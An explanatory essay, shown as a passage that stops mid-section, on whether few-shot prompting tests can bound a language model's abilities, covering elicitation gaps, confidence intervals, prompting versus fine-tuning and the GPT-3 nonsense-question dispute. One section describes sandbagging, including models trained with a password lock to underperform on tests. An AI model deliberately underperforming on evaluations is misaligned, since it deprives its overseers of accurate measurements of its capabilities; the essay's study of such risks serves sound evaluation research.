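# Whether few-shot prompting tests can bound what a language model can do

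## What a few-shot test is and what it would mean to bound an ability

A few-shot test measures how well a language model performs a task when its prompt contains a few solved examples, which researchers call demonstrations. The prompt ends with a new case whose answer is missing, and the tester scores what the model writes next. A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed during the test, so it has only its earlier training and the prompt to go on.

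Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made few-shot testing standard when they used it to test OpenAI's GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets. Developers have since used few-shot scores to compare models. Some people also want a score to show what a model cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often assume that a model is unlikely to cause harm with an ability it does not show in testing. Whether a low few-shot score can support that assumption depends on how far a better prompt, a tool or some extra training would raise the score.

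### A prompt and its score

Here is a complete few-shot prompt for translating single words:

```
Translate French to English.
fromage → cheese
chien → dog
maison → house
livre →
```

A k-shot prompt contains k demonstrations, so this one, with three, is a 3-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt states the task or question without any solved example. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window, and drew them at random from the task's training set for each test item.

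The right continuation is "book". Under strict exact matching, the model gets a point for that word and none for "novel", and its score is the share of items it gets right. On multiple-choice questions, the model often doesn't need to write anything. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and marks the item correct if the right option has the highest. Brown and colleagues did this, usually averaging over the length of each option so that long answers weren't penalized for their length.

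When an answer runs to several lines, the tester has to find the final answer in the text, and the method used can greatly change the score. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, one solved example from GSM8K (a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems) and scored the same solutions in two ways. A rule that looked for the dataset's own answer marker found 3.0% correct. When they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, the figure was 86.9%. Formatting accounted for almost all of the difference, since 96.5% of the answers were invalid under the marker rule. With sixteen examples in the prompt, the marker rule gave 81.1%, mostly because the model had picked up the format. Testers can also loosen the rule, as *ShopX* (2026), a report on a shopping model,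 does for GSM8K by stripping out commas and dollar signs and taking the last number in the text.

So demonstrations carry a good deal of information about what kind of answer the tester wants. LAMBADA, a dataset in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, is another example. Without examples, the prompt doesn't indicate that the answer must be exactly one word. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 76.2% on it with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several in a fill-in-the-blank layout. Newer models tuned for reasoning need less of this help, and Pushkin and colleagues found that examples can lower these models' scores.

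Researchers use the term in-context learning for any change in a model's behavior that comes from its prompt, with its weights unchanged. The term doesn't specify what the examples contribute. They may help the model identify a task it already learned in training (task recognition), or the model may learn a new mapping from inputs to answers from them (task learning). Task recognition is surely the better explanation for the French prompt, because nobody could work out the meaning of "livre" from "chien → dog".

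### Which models still face few-shot tests

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. Given a question without demonstrations, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, because both are plausible text. Demonstrations make the intended continuation much more likely. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, converse or reason at length, and it will usually answer the question even without demonstrations.

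Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training that changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Fine-tuning on a demonstration changes the model lastingly, while putting it in a prompt affects only the answers to that prompt.

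Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Testers originally got models to produce it by including reasoning in the demonstrations, and later by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step". Many current models write it without being prompted to.

Tests of post-trained models now often use no examples. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses zero-shot settings for most benchmarks and three examples for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Reports on base models still include few-shot tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the number of shots beside every score of its base model. The model scores 74.1 with five examples on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, 93.0 with eight on GSM8K, and 42.3 with twenty-five on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also lists shot counts, which range from 0 to 25. Developers also use base model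 scores to guide decisions during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks for this purpose, separate from its developers' tests of chat models.

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) compares very small base models. With four examples on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 58.38 and Gemma-3 270M scored 0.00. A model as small as Gemma-3 270M may well be unable to solve such problems, but the zero comes from only one way of prompting it, so the score alone doesn't show that it can't.

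### Exhibiting and possessing an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give informal definitions of exhibiting and possessing an ability, because they knew of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs under the prompt in use. It *possesses* the ability if some "reasonable" prompt would make the model exhibit it.

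A reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. It is reasonable for the prompt to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not for it to contain a French–English dictionary, because the model would then only have to look the words up. Without this restriction, every model that can copy text would count as having nearly every ability. It is less clear where the line falls between three translated words and a whole dictionary, and they don't try to draw it exactly.

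On these definitions, the Gemma model did not exhibit an ability to solve GSM8K problems in that test. Showing that it does not possess the ability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their experiments avoid it by using models they trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so the testers already know what the model can do. They call these models password-locked.

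Elicitation means any effort to get a model to show an ability, whether by prompts, sampling, tools or fine-tuning. One kind is adversarial prompting, the search for prompts that bring out behaviour ordinary prompts do not.

### Why the lower bound is easy and the upper bound is not

Write s(M, p) for the score of model M under prompt p, with the test items and the scoring rule held fixed. Here p stands for everything the tester chose about the prompt (instruction, examples, layout), with each new case slotted in at the end. If P is a set of prompts and p₀ is the one that the tester used, then

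max s(M, p) over all p in P ≥ s(M, p₀)

simply because p₀ belongs to P. A lower bound is a figure that the model's best performance is at least as high as, and this inequality is the whole proof that a test supplies one.

An upper bound is a figure U that the best performance does not exceed, which means that s(M, p) ≤ U for every p in P. A single test measures only one of those values, so claiming a bound requires a further argument about prompts and methods that the tester did not try. The tester might argue that many varied prompts all levelled off at the same score, or that even fine-tuning failed to raise it. Either could be a good argument, but it would need evidence beyond s(M, p₀).

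The untried prompts are a practical worry as well as a logical one, because small changes in p can raise or lower the score. *Think Twice* (2026) reports scores for a range of base models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, in a default format and with five examples. With the examples, one model's score rose from 52.53 to 54.80, and another's fell from 77.35 to 71.91. A tester who ran only the five-shot version on the second model would have reported a correct lower bound, but it would have been more than five points below the model's score in the default format.

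The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that a test found and the best score that a stated elicitation effort would find. The effort has to be stated because an afternoon of rewording prompts and a month of fine-tuning would reach different best scores, and so leave different gaps. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report such results, argues that a published claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those abilities.

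The lower bound also has limits. It holds for the items in the test, and Barnett and Thiergart note that 60% on a standard question set predicts about 60% on further questions from that set, while real work does not come from a question set. It is also a bound on a score, and a model can earn points without having the skill. Gemma-3 270M scored 24.47 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, but random guessing among four options would earn about 25. Higher scores can also mislead if they come from pattern completion, where a model continues the surface regularities of a prompt or of familiar text without the skill the test is named after.

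### Sampling error is a separate matter

Suppose that a model answers 12 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 6%. A different 200 questions from the same pool would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different. For n questions, an observed share q and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula puts the ends of the 95% interval at

[q + z²/2n ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

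which here comes to about 3.5% and 10.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this formula, or a simple Bayesian alternative, over the textbook one that relies on the normal distribution. Their simulations showed that the textbook intervals are usually too narrow when a test has few questions. The textbook formula also breaks down at exactly the score that would matter most for a claim of inability. If a model gets 0 of 200 right, the textbook interval has no width at all, as if the tester had proved that the true rate is zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs up to about 1.9%.

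The interval of 3.5% to 10.2% accounts only for luck in the draw of questions, and it applies only to this prompt. If the model answered 1,200 of 20,000 questions correctly, the interval would shrink to roughly 5.7% to 6.3%, but the model might still score 40% with another prompt. More questions reduce sampling error but don't change the elicitation gap. For a score of zero on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of about 0.3%, which is very precise but still applies only to the prompt used.

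Both kinds of error occur together when someone searches for prompts. If a tester tries fifty prompts on the same 200 questions, the top score will be partly due to luck, so the tester needs new questions to measure how well the best prompt works. Brown and colleagues took this precaution when a dataset had separate development and test sets. They chose the number of examples using the development set and reported the score on the test set.

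### Three ceilings

"The most that a model could do" can mean at least three different maximums, and an upper bound on one may be far too low for another.

The ceiling over prompts is the highest s(M, p) over all reasonable prompts p, with one attempt per question and no outside help. The definition of possessing an ability uses this ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out abilities that someone with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.

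A higher ceiling also includes what the model can do with tools and repeated attempts. The model may run code, or work inside a scaffold, a program that feeds results back to it and prompts it for the next step. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo's score on one category of a cybersecurity benchmark rose from 5% to 71% on a first attempt under a new scaffold, and to 100% with several attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats even a provider's own evaluation as a lower bound, because an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. Repetition alone can also make success much more likely. If a model solves a problem in 6% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The result is usable only if there is some way to tell which attempt succeeded.

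The ceiling over fine-tuning is the best score that any permitted training run f could produce, s(f(M), p), although f(M) is no longer M. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes testing a bare model from testing a whole deployed system. For a bare model, a prompt or a tool's output is one more input to the same model, while fine-tuning produces a different model. For a deployed system, adding a tool also produces a different system. Which ceiling matters in practice depends on who might try to elicit the ability. A customer who can only send prompts to a company's server faces a different ceiling from someone who has downloaded the weights.

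Each ceiling needs limits on what counts as elicitation. A prompt can contain the answer key, a tool can be a stronger model, and a large enough training run can add a skill the model lacked. Without limits, the ceiling is 100% for almost any test and no longer shows what the model itself could do.

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about what a few-shot score shows. Some hold that few-shot scores track what a model can do well enough to guide decisions. Others stress that a few-shot failure cannot show that an ability is absent, because an untried prompt or a little training might bring it out. A third group distrusts high scores because they may reflect pattern completion. And some evaluators think an ability can only be bounded for a stated amount of effort. Such a bound would mean that nobody who puts that much effort into prompts, tools and training will get the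 model to perform above a given level.

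## The view that few-shot scores track what a model can do

People who rely on few-shot scores expect a model with enough good examples in its prompt to score about as well as it would after fine-tuning. They also expect a model that trails another on a few-shot test to still trail it after developers fine-tune both. They need not believe that a score equals the best a model could do. If both expectations hold, a very low score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, and testers can save the cost of a training run.

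The argument for it runs in four steps:

1. Pre-training on huge amounts of text gives a language model nearly all of its abilities.
2. A vague prompt can hide an ability, but a handful of solved examples makes clear what the tester wants.
3. The weights don't change during the test, so the model already had whatever ability it shows.
4. As the examples in the prompt multiply, they come to hold the same information as a fine-tuning dataset, so the score should approach the one that fine-tuning would reach.

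Few-shot prompting leaves a model's weights fixed, so a model that translates a sentence correctly could already translate, or could already learn to from a few examples. But if the model fails, the fixed weights are no reason to think it would still fail after some training. Conclusions from failure depend on how well a few examples specify a task and on how close prompting comes to fine-tuning, and both need evidence.

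### GPT-3 beside fine-tuned systems

In 2020, the usual way to get a high score on a language task was to fine-tune a model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's scores with those of the best fine-tuned systems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of factual questions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (weights) and T5-11B has 11 billion. RAG could search a collection of documents, while the others relied on what they had learned in training.

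| System | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned after extra pre-training for question answering | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with document search | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

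On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat every fine-tuned system in the table, including the one that used a search engine. The WebQuestions scores are better evidence that examples specify a task. GPT-3 scored 27 points higher there with a few-shot prompt than with a zero-shot prompt, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike most of its training data. A tester who used only the zero-shot prompt would have badly underestimated what GPT-3 could do.

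GPT-3 still trailed the best fine-tuned systems on Natural Questions, where Brown and colleagues thought the fine-grained questions about Wikipedia might be testing the limits of what it had stored. It also trailed them on StoryCloze, which tests choosing the right ending to a story (87.7% against 91.8%, with 70 examples in the prompt), and on HellaSwag, a similar test (79.3% against 85.6%). But the gap had been closing fast. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had scored only 4% on Natural Questions. Across the models that Brown and colleagues trained, from 125 million parameters up, few-shot scores also rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did.

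These comparisons are limited because they use different models. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for future work, so its win over T5-11B on TriviaQA may just reflect that it was sixteen times the size. Measuring how close prompting comes to fine-tuning requires doing both to the same model.

### A proof with unlimited resources

If prompting falls short of fine-tuning only because prompts hold too few examples, the gap should close at some number of examples. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, offers a proof that it does. The proof starts from the fact that supervised fine-tuning is an ordinary computation on a finite dataset, so a computer could in principle reproduce whatever the fine-tuned model does. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are Turing-complete if they have unlimited memory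 and time, which means that they can carry out any computation. Sharma concludes that the base model can reproduce the fine-tuned model's behavior if its prompt contains the fine-tuning dataset. For any tolerance ε, there is a number of examples N at which

TV(P_base(y | x, prompt), P_fine(y | x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the new case, y is an answer, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of answers. It ranges from 0 to 1. For typical tasks, Sharma puts ε on the order of 1/√N.

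Sharma also derives how many examples would be enough. Suppose that the prompted model has to match the fine-tuned one's choice of next token (a word or word fragment) in m different contexts, with a vocabulary of V tokens and a probability of at most δ of missing the tolerance. The number of examples is then on the order of

(mV/ε²) log(m/δ)

With 100 contexts, 50,000 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Sharma gets about 4.6 billion examples. A second formula covers prompts that contain only examples similar to the case at hand, for answers l tokens long:

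(l log V/ε²) log(1/δ)

With the same values and a constant factor of 1, that comes to about 5,000 examples for a one-token answer and 500,000 for a 100-token answer. Simple classification needs far fewer examples. If the fine-tuned model is a linear classifier, which labels a case by adding up weighted features, Sharma estimates that about 500 examples close to the new case are enough.

A few-shot test falls far short of these numbers. With five examples, 1/√N is about 0.45, which rules out very little on a scale that ends at 1. The main theorem also assumes unlimited context and access to the dataset the fine-tuner would use, and a tester with five examples has neither.

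More examples wouldn't fully repair the argument, though. In the results with definite data sizes, the guaranteed distance is ε + η, where η is the base model's error in learning from its prompt. Sharma assumes that η is small, but anyone who doubts that few-shot scores track ability doubts that assumption. The appeal to Turing completeness has a similar gap. For any computation, there are weights with which a transformer would perform it, but it doesn't follow that the weights produced by pre-training can perform every computation a prompt might call for. Sharma suggests that 30 well-chosen examples could nearly match fine-tuning on 50,000 in sorting customer-support requests, and leaves tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

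### What an advantage for fine-tuning measures

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) shows how to find a lower bound on the error, rather than assuming it is small, by fine-tuning the same model on the same examples. The paper measures predictions in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 needs −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits to encode it, and better predictions need fewer. The gain from a set of examples is how many fewer bits the model needs on new cases with the examples than without them.

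Let G be the average gain of an ideal predictor, one that extracts everything the examples reveal about a new case. No method can beat G on average. If the examples all fit in the context window and the model's internal record of the prompt keeps them, the information is all there, and a prompted model can fall short of G only by failing to use it. Chlon and Huang call the shortfall the decoding loss. Writing it as L, the prompted model gains G − L and the fine-tuned model gains at most G, so

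(gain from fine-tuning) − (gain from prompting) ≤ G − (G − L) = L

Suppose the ideal gain is 10 bits and the prompted model gains 7. Fine-tuning on the same examples can then gain at most 3 bits more. In practice nobody knows the ideal gain, but the fine-tuned model's lead still gives a minimum for how much the prompted model misses. If the fine-tuned model gains 1 bit more, the prompted model must be missing at least 1 bit of the available gain. A tie proves much less, because the training run may have been poor.

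One of their experiments comes close to the ideal case for this view. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 104,000 parameters, to learn regression problems (predicting a number from several others) from examples in its context. When the examples fit in its window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made its predictions worse, and prompting beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits on a block of sixteen new cases. They estimated the decoding loss at under half a bit. Fine-tuning overtook prompting only when there were far more examples than the window could hold. With a window of 16 examples, this happened from 256 examples on.

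That network had been trained only to learn from its context. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did less well. Chlon and Huang gave it passages of Shakespeare, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and tested it on other passages. Fine-tuning did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 lost at least that much through imperfect use of its prompt. The fine-tuned model gave each correct token a probability 27% to 46% higher on average (geometric mean). They attribute the loss to the probabilities GPT-2 assigns by default to different kinds of text, which the prompt had not fully corrected. This is a problem for the claim that a few examples are enough to specify a task, because examples should be best at conveying the kind of output wanted.

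The result also concerns probabilities in a small, old model, and half a bit per token need not change which answers a tester marks correct. A more important limit for bounding an ability is that the inequality covers only fine-tuning on the examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ten thousand other examples would provide more information, so G would be higher.

### The same model and the same examples

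*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), compared the two methods like for like. They gave each method 16 examples and used seven base models from the 2022 OPT family, with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Two of their tasks, MNLI and RTE, ask whether one sentence follows from another, and a third, QQP, asks whether two questions mean the same thing. They drew ten different sets of examples for each setting because the results of both methods can vary a lot with the examples chosen. They also used test sets designed to reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words.

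Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but on the trick questions the result depended on model size. At 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning was ahead by 12 points for models that had learned from RTE examples and by 9 for those that had learned from MNLI. At 13 billion, it was ahead by 11 and 8. At 30 billion, it was 2 points behind with RTE examples and level with MNLI. The 30-billion result is probably the best evidence for the view in any of these comparisons, since it fits the idea that larger models make better use of their prompts, but one model size on two datasets is weak evidence of a trend.

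Agreement between prompting and fine-tuning can mislead, as the QQP results show. Most of the prompted models scored below the baseline of always giving the more common answer, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models scored above it. If both methods fail with 16 examples, 16 may simply be too few. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't add many more examples to the prompts, because 32 RTE examples overflowed OPT's window of 2,048 tokens. They could fine-tune on more, and with up to 128 examples the larger models improved on the trick questions. Some newer models have windows of a million tokens, so window size is mostly no longer an obstacle for short questions.

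*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods as the number of examples grows. It uses artificial languages, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each model gets between 1 and 1,024 strings of symbols generated by a grammar, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, with no instructions. It must then give new correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score is the chance that a random correct string ranks above a random incorrect one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, none newer than 2024, and compared each method at its best number of training passes or repetitions.

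With enough training strings (512, for instance), every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples, model family averages ranged from 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral to 0.59 for Llama-3, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the older Llama-2-7B. Contrary to the view's prediction, fine-tuning's lead grew in most models as the number of examples increased. The exceptions were Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, where prompting scored close to fine-tuning.

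These results support the claim about rankings a little better. Qwen, Mistral and Llama-2 were the top three families under both methods, and Llama-3 was last under both. But the fine-tuned averages, taken over several amounts of data, lay between 0.88 and 0.93. The few-shot scores put the families in roughly the right order but exaggerated the differences between them several times over.

A defender of the view can answer that an invented grammar is a strange test of it, because the view is about abilities a model already has from pre-training. The models had no such abilities with this grammar, so fine-tuning must have taught them something new. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it accepts that few-shot scores don't bound what a model could learn. The reply also doesn't explain why prompted scores changed a good deal when Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar and changed only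 the symbols. Those scores were worst for symbols that had hardly appeared in pre-training, and fine-tuned scores changed less. A low few-shot score can therefore come from unfamiliar notation.

Other studies have found that prompting outperforms fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues, who fine-tuned for 50 passes through the data, say that some of these studies fine-tuned only briefly, for one pass in one case and two to five in another. Prompting also did better in narrow settings, such as questions about rarely mentioned facts, or with very many examples in the prompt, where fine-tuning made models lose some of their general language ability. Several studies that favored fine-tuning also had flaws, such as different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples. Results on unfamiliar material conflict even in the better-controlled studies. Ghosh and colleagues found the two methods equal on grammars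 that differed from the one the models had learned, but when they repeated a test on MNLI, fine-tuning generalized better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

### Base GPT-4 on agent tasks

All of these tests have short answers or short strings. The view fits the results less well on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. METR (2024), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold on 195 such tasks, including fixing faulty servers, building small web services and looking up answers online. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained from that base model, succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR compares this difference to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

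Treating the base model's score as its limit would have underestimated a version that OpenAI had already released by a factor of six. That gap is easy to overstate, because the base model's prompt contained a few-shot demonstration of how an agent behaves, not a large set of worked tasks. METR spent only a day or two trying to improve it and thinks better results were probably possible. METR had also selected some groups of tasks because an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a post-trained model, could do at least one task in the group, which would tend to widen the gap.

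The experiment shows how hard it can be to supply examples of agent tasks, but not that a base model fails at those tasks however many examples it gets. "Livre" needs only a one-word reply, whereas a worked example of repairing a server is long and shows one route to one solution. The next server will have a different fault. In an agent task, the model also has to notice mistakes and change course, and it isn't obvious that any short list of examples specifies how to do that.

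METR's other result supports the view more. METR started with the 30% model and added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Prompted scores may therefore be a much better guide to a model that has already had competent post-training than to its base model. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, and it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which probably adjusts a small part of the model.

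### What would have to be true

A low few-shot score is good evidence of inability only if the decoding loss is small for that model on that task. The examples must fit in the context window and make clear what the tester wants, and the model must be good at using them. Larger or newer models are not necessarily better at using examples. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model learned the artificial grammar from its prompt better than its newer 12-billion-parameter model did.

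The view is most plausible when applied to a customer who can only send prompts and has no better examples than the tester had. Few-shot scores would not bound what a group with the weights and its own large dataset could achieve, even if the decoding loss were zero.

Finally, the shortfall has to be predictable. If testers had to fine-tune every model on every task to find the shortfall, the few-shot test would be pointless. The view needs something like a calibration, in which testers fine-tune on a sample of tasks, measure how far the few-shot scores fall short, and show that the shortfall is similar on the remaining tasks. The comparisons so far don't provide that calibration. The shortfall was roughly zero for the largest OPT model and 25 points for base GPT-4 as an agent, and for the artificial grammars it varied with the model and even with the choice of symbols.

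## The view that a few-shot failure cannot show an ability is absent

Without such a calibration, a tester can't tell how much of a low score is due to the prompt. Some people therefore treat a failure as almost no evidence that an ability is missing. Their slogan comes from Gwern, a writer and independent researcher who experimented with GPT-3 soon after its release. In July 2020 he wrote on Twitter, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means generating text from a model. Gwern added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, in the end he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked.

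On this view, few-shot tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that the model has the ability. A failure shows only that the particular prompt didn't work, and prompts fail for many reasons unrelated to the ability.

### Ways to fail at something the model can do

The prompt may leave the task ambiguous. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) give the example of "Translate French to English:" followed by a single French sentence. A person would read this as an instruction, but a base model may well continue with a second French sentence. Reynolds and McDonell advise testers to write prompts that rule out unwanted continuations as well as allowing the wanted one.

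Examples reduce this ambiguity, but even correct examples can mislead a model. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same examples could move performance from near the best published results to the level of random guessing.

The model may also fail because it handles the format badly. GPT-3 processes text in fragments that often don't line up with the digits of a long number, and Gwern reported in 2020 that its arithmetic improved enormously when people put commas in the numbers. A test without commas would have measured how well the model handled an awkward notation as well as how well it did arithmetic.

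A model can also fail a few-shot test because the prompt asks for only the answer. The model does a limited amount of computation before each token, and such a prompt leaves no room for intermediate steps. Early users found that GPT-3 could miss a simple math problem when asked for the answer immediately, but solve it when the prompt recast the problem as a dialogue that worked through the steps.

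Finally, the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test. A model might do this because someone trained it to, or, as some researchers fear, because it has goals that a high score would obstruct. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues imitate sandbagging. On MMLU, they did badly without the password even when their prompts included a solved example, because the training had covered prompts of that kind. Sandbagging is therefore a much harder problem for few-shot tests than a badly formatted prompt, which a tester can fix by trying other formats. A developer can easily train a model to ignore whatever examples the tester supplies.

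A base model can underperform without doing so deliberately, because it is trained to predict the most likely continuation of its prompt. If the prompt reads as though a careless or ignorant person wrote it, that continuation contains mistakes.

### The nonsense questions

A dispute over GPT-3 shows how hard it can be to tell these causes from a missing ability. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary questions with sensible answers, on topics such as presidents and life expectancy. GPT-3 did well on trivia and on much of what Lacker called common sense. But when he asked it nonsense questions, it answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

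Lacker wrote that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to call a question nonsense. His test showed only that GPT-3 didn't *exhibit* this ability under the default prompt. He pointed out himself that the prompt had no examples of nonsense questions and that other prompts did better. All five examples in the prompt had straight answers, so giving another was the obvious way to continue the pattern.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, changed the prompt to describe a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real". He also added two nonsense questions as examples. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Arram Sabeti used this prompt to ask GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit, and it answered "yo be real". GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of about 36%, against 17.5% for the next most likely option, which led to the answer that a quoit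 has two bonks. Cammarata told Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky.

Sabeti therefore ran a larger test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed asked for the volume of a square, which many people would also miss. Five of the seven sensible questions it wrongly flagged were ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as what was in Sabeti's pocket.

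GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones. A model with no ability to separate them would have had similar rates for both. The difference is quite strong evidence that GPT-3 had gained some of this ability from training, and so that its failure in Lacker's test was not due to a complete lack of it.

But Sabeti also found errors that make the success look less impressive. At first GPT-3 rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. He noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, so the examples had linked the word to rejection. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed the error, and the 29 includes this corrected result. He then wrote eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including one asking why Hawaii has so many rainbows. He left all eight out of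 his totals.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, investigated this weakness two years later, using a similar prompt from *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called rictic. That prompt used the same "yo be real" reply but gave no examples. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones and would reject any sensible question that was odd enough. He added three examples and a third permitted answer, "I don't know", so that GPT-3 would not have to call a question nonsense when it lacked the answer.

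GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there were as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to tell the three categories apart better than chance on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

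Davis's result doesn't overturn Sabeti's, since both show GPT-3 doing better than chance but unreliably. It does undermine describing the ability as recognizing nonsense. The changed prompts proved a weaker claim, that GPT-3 could reply differently to many nonsense questions than to many sensible ones. The errors Davis found don't prove that GPT-3 couldn't recognize nonsense, because they also came from particular prompts.

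A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* argued that the new prompts made the task far easier by announcing that some questions would be nonsense. The commenter supposed, for illustration, that one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. A reader would then need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000 to become 80% confident that a question is nonsense. If the prompt has already raised the chance to one in three, evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 is enough. A crude cue, such as words from unrelated subjects in one sentence, might multiply the odds by 8, but hardly by 40,000.

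I think this is the best argument on Lacker's side, because it explains why his unannounced questions tested something that Cammarata's prompt did not.

It also doesn't restore the claim that GPT-3 lacked the ability altogether. Later in 2022 another commenter reported that ChatGPT, a post-trained model, handled a set of such questions with no special prompt. That is weak evidence about GPT-3 itself, since further training had changed the weights.

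### Higher scores from the same models

The nonsense questions were few and hand-picked. In three other cases from 2021 and 2022, all with ordinary scoring, the standard few-shot prompt scored lower than another prompt.

Reynolds and McDonell tested French-to-English translation with a prompt in the style of the original GPT-3 paper and with a plain layout that had only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. The table shows BLEU scores for Curie, which they took to be the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

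| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style, as reproduced | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

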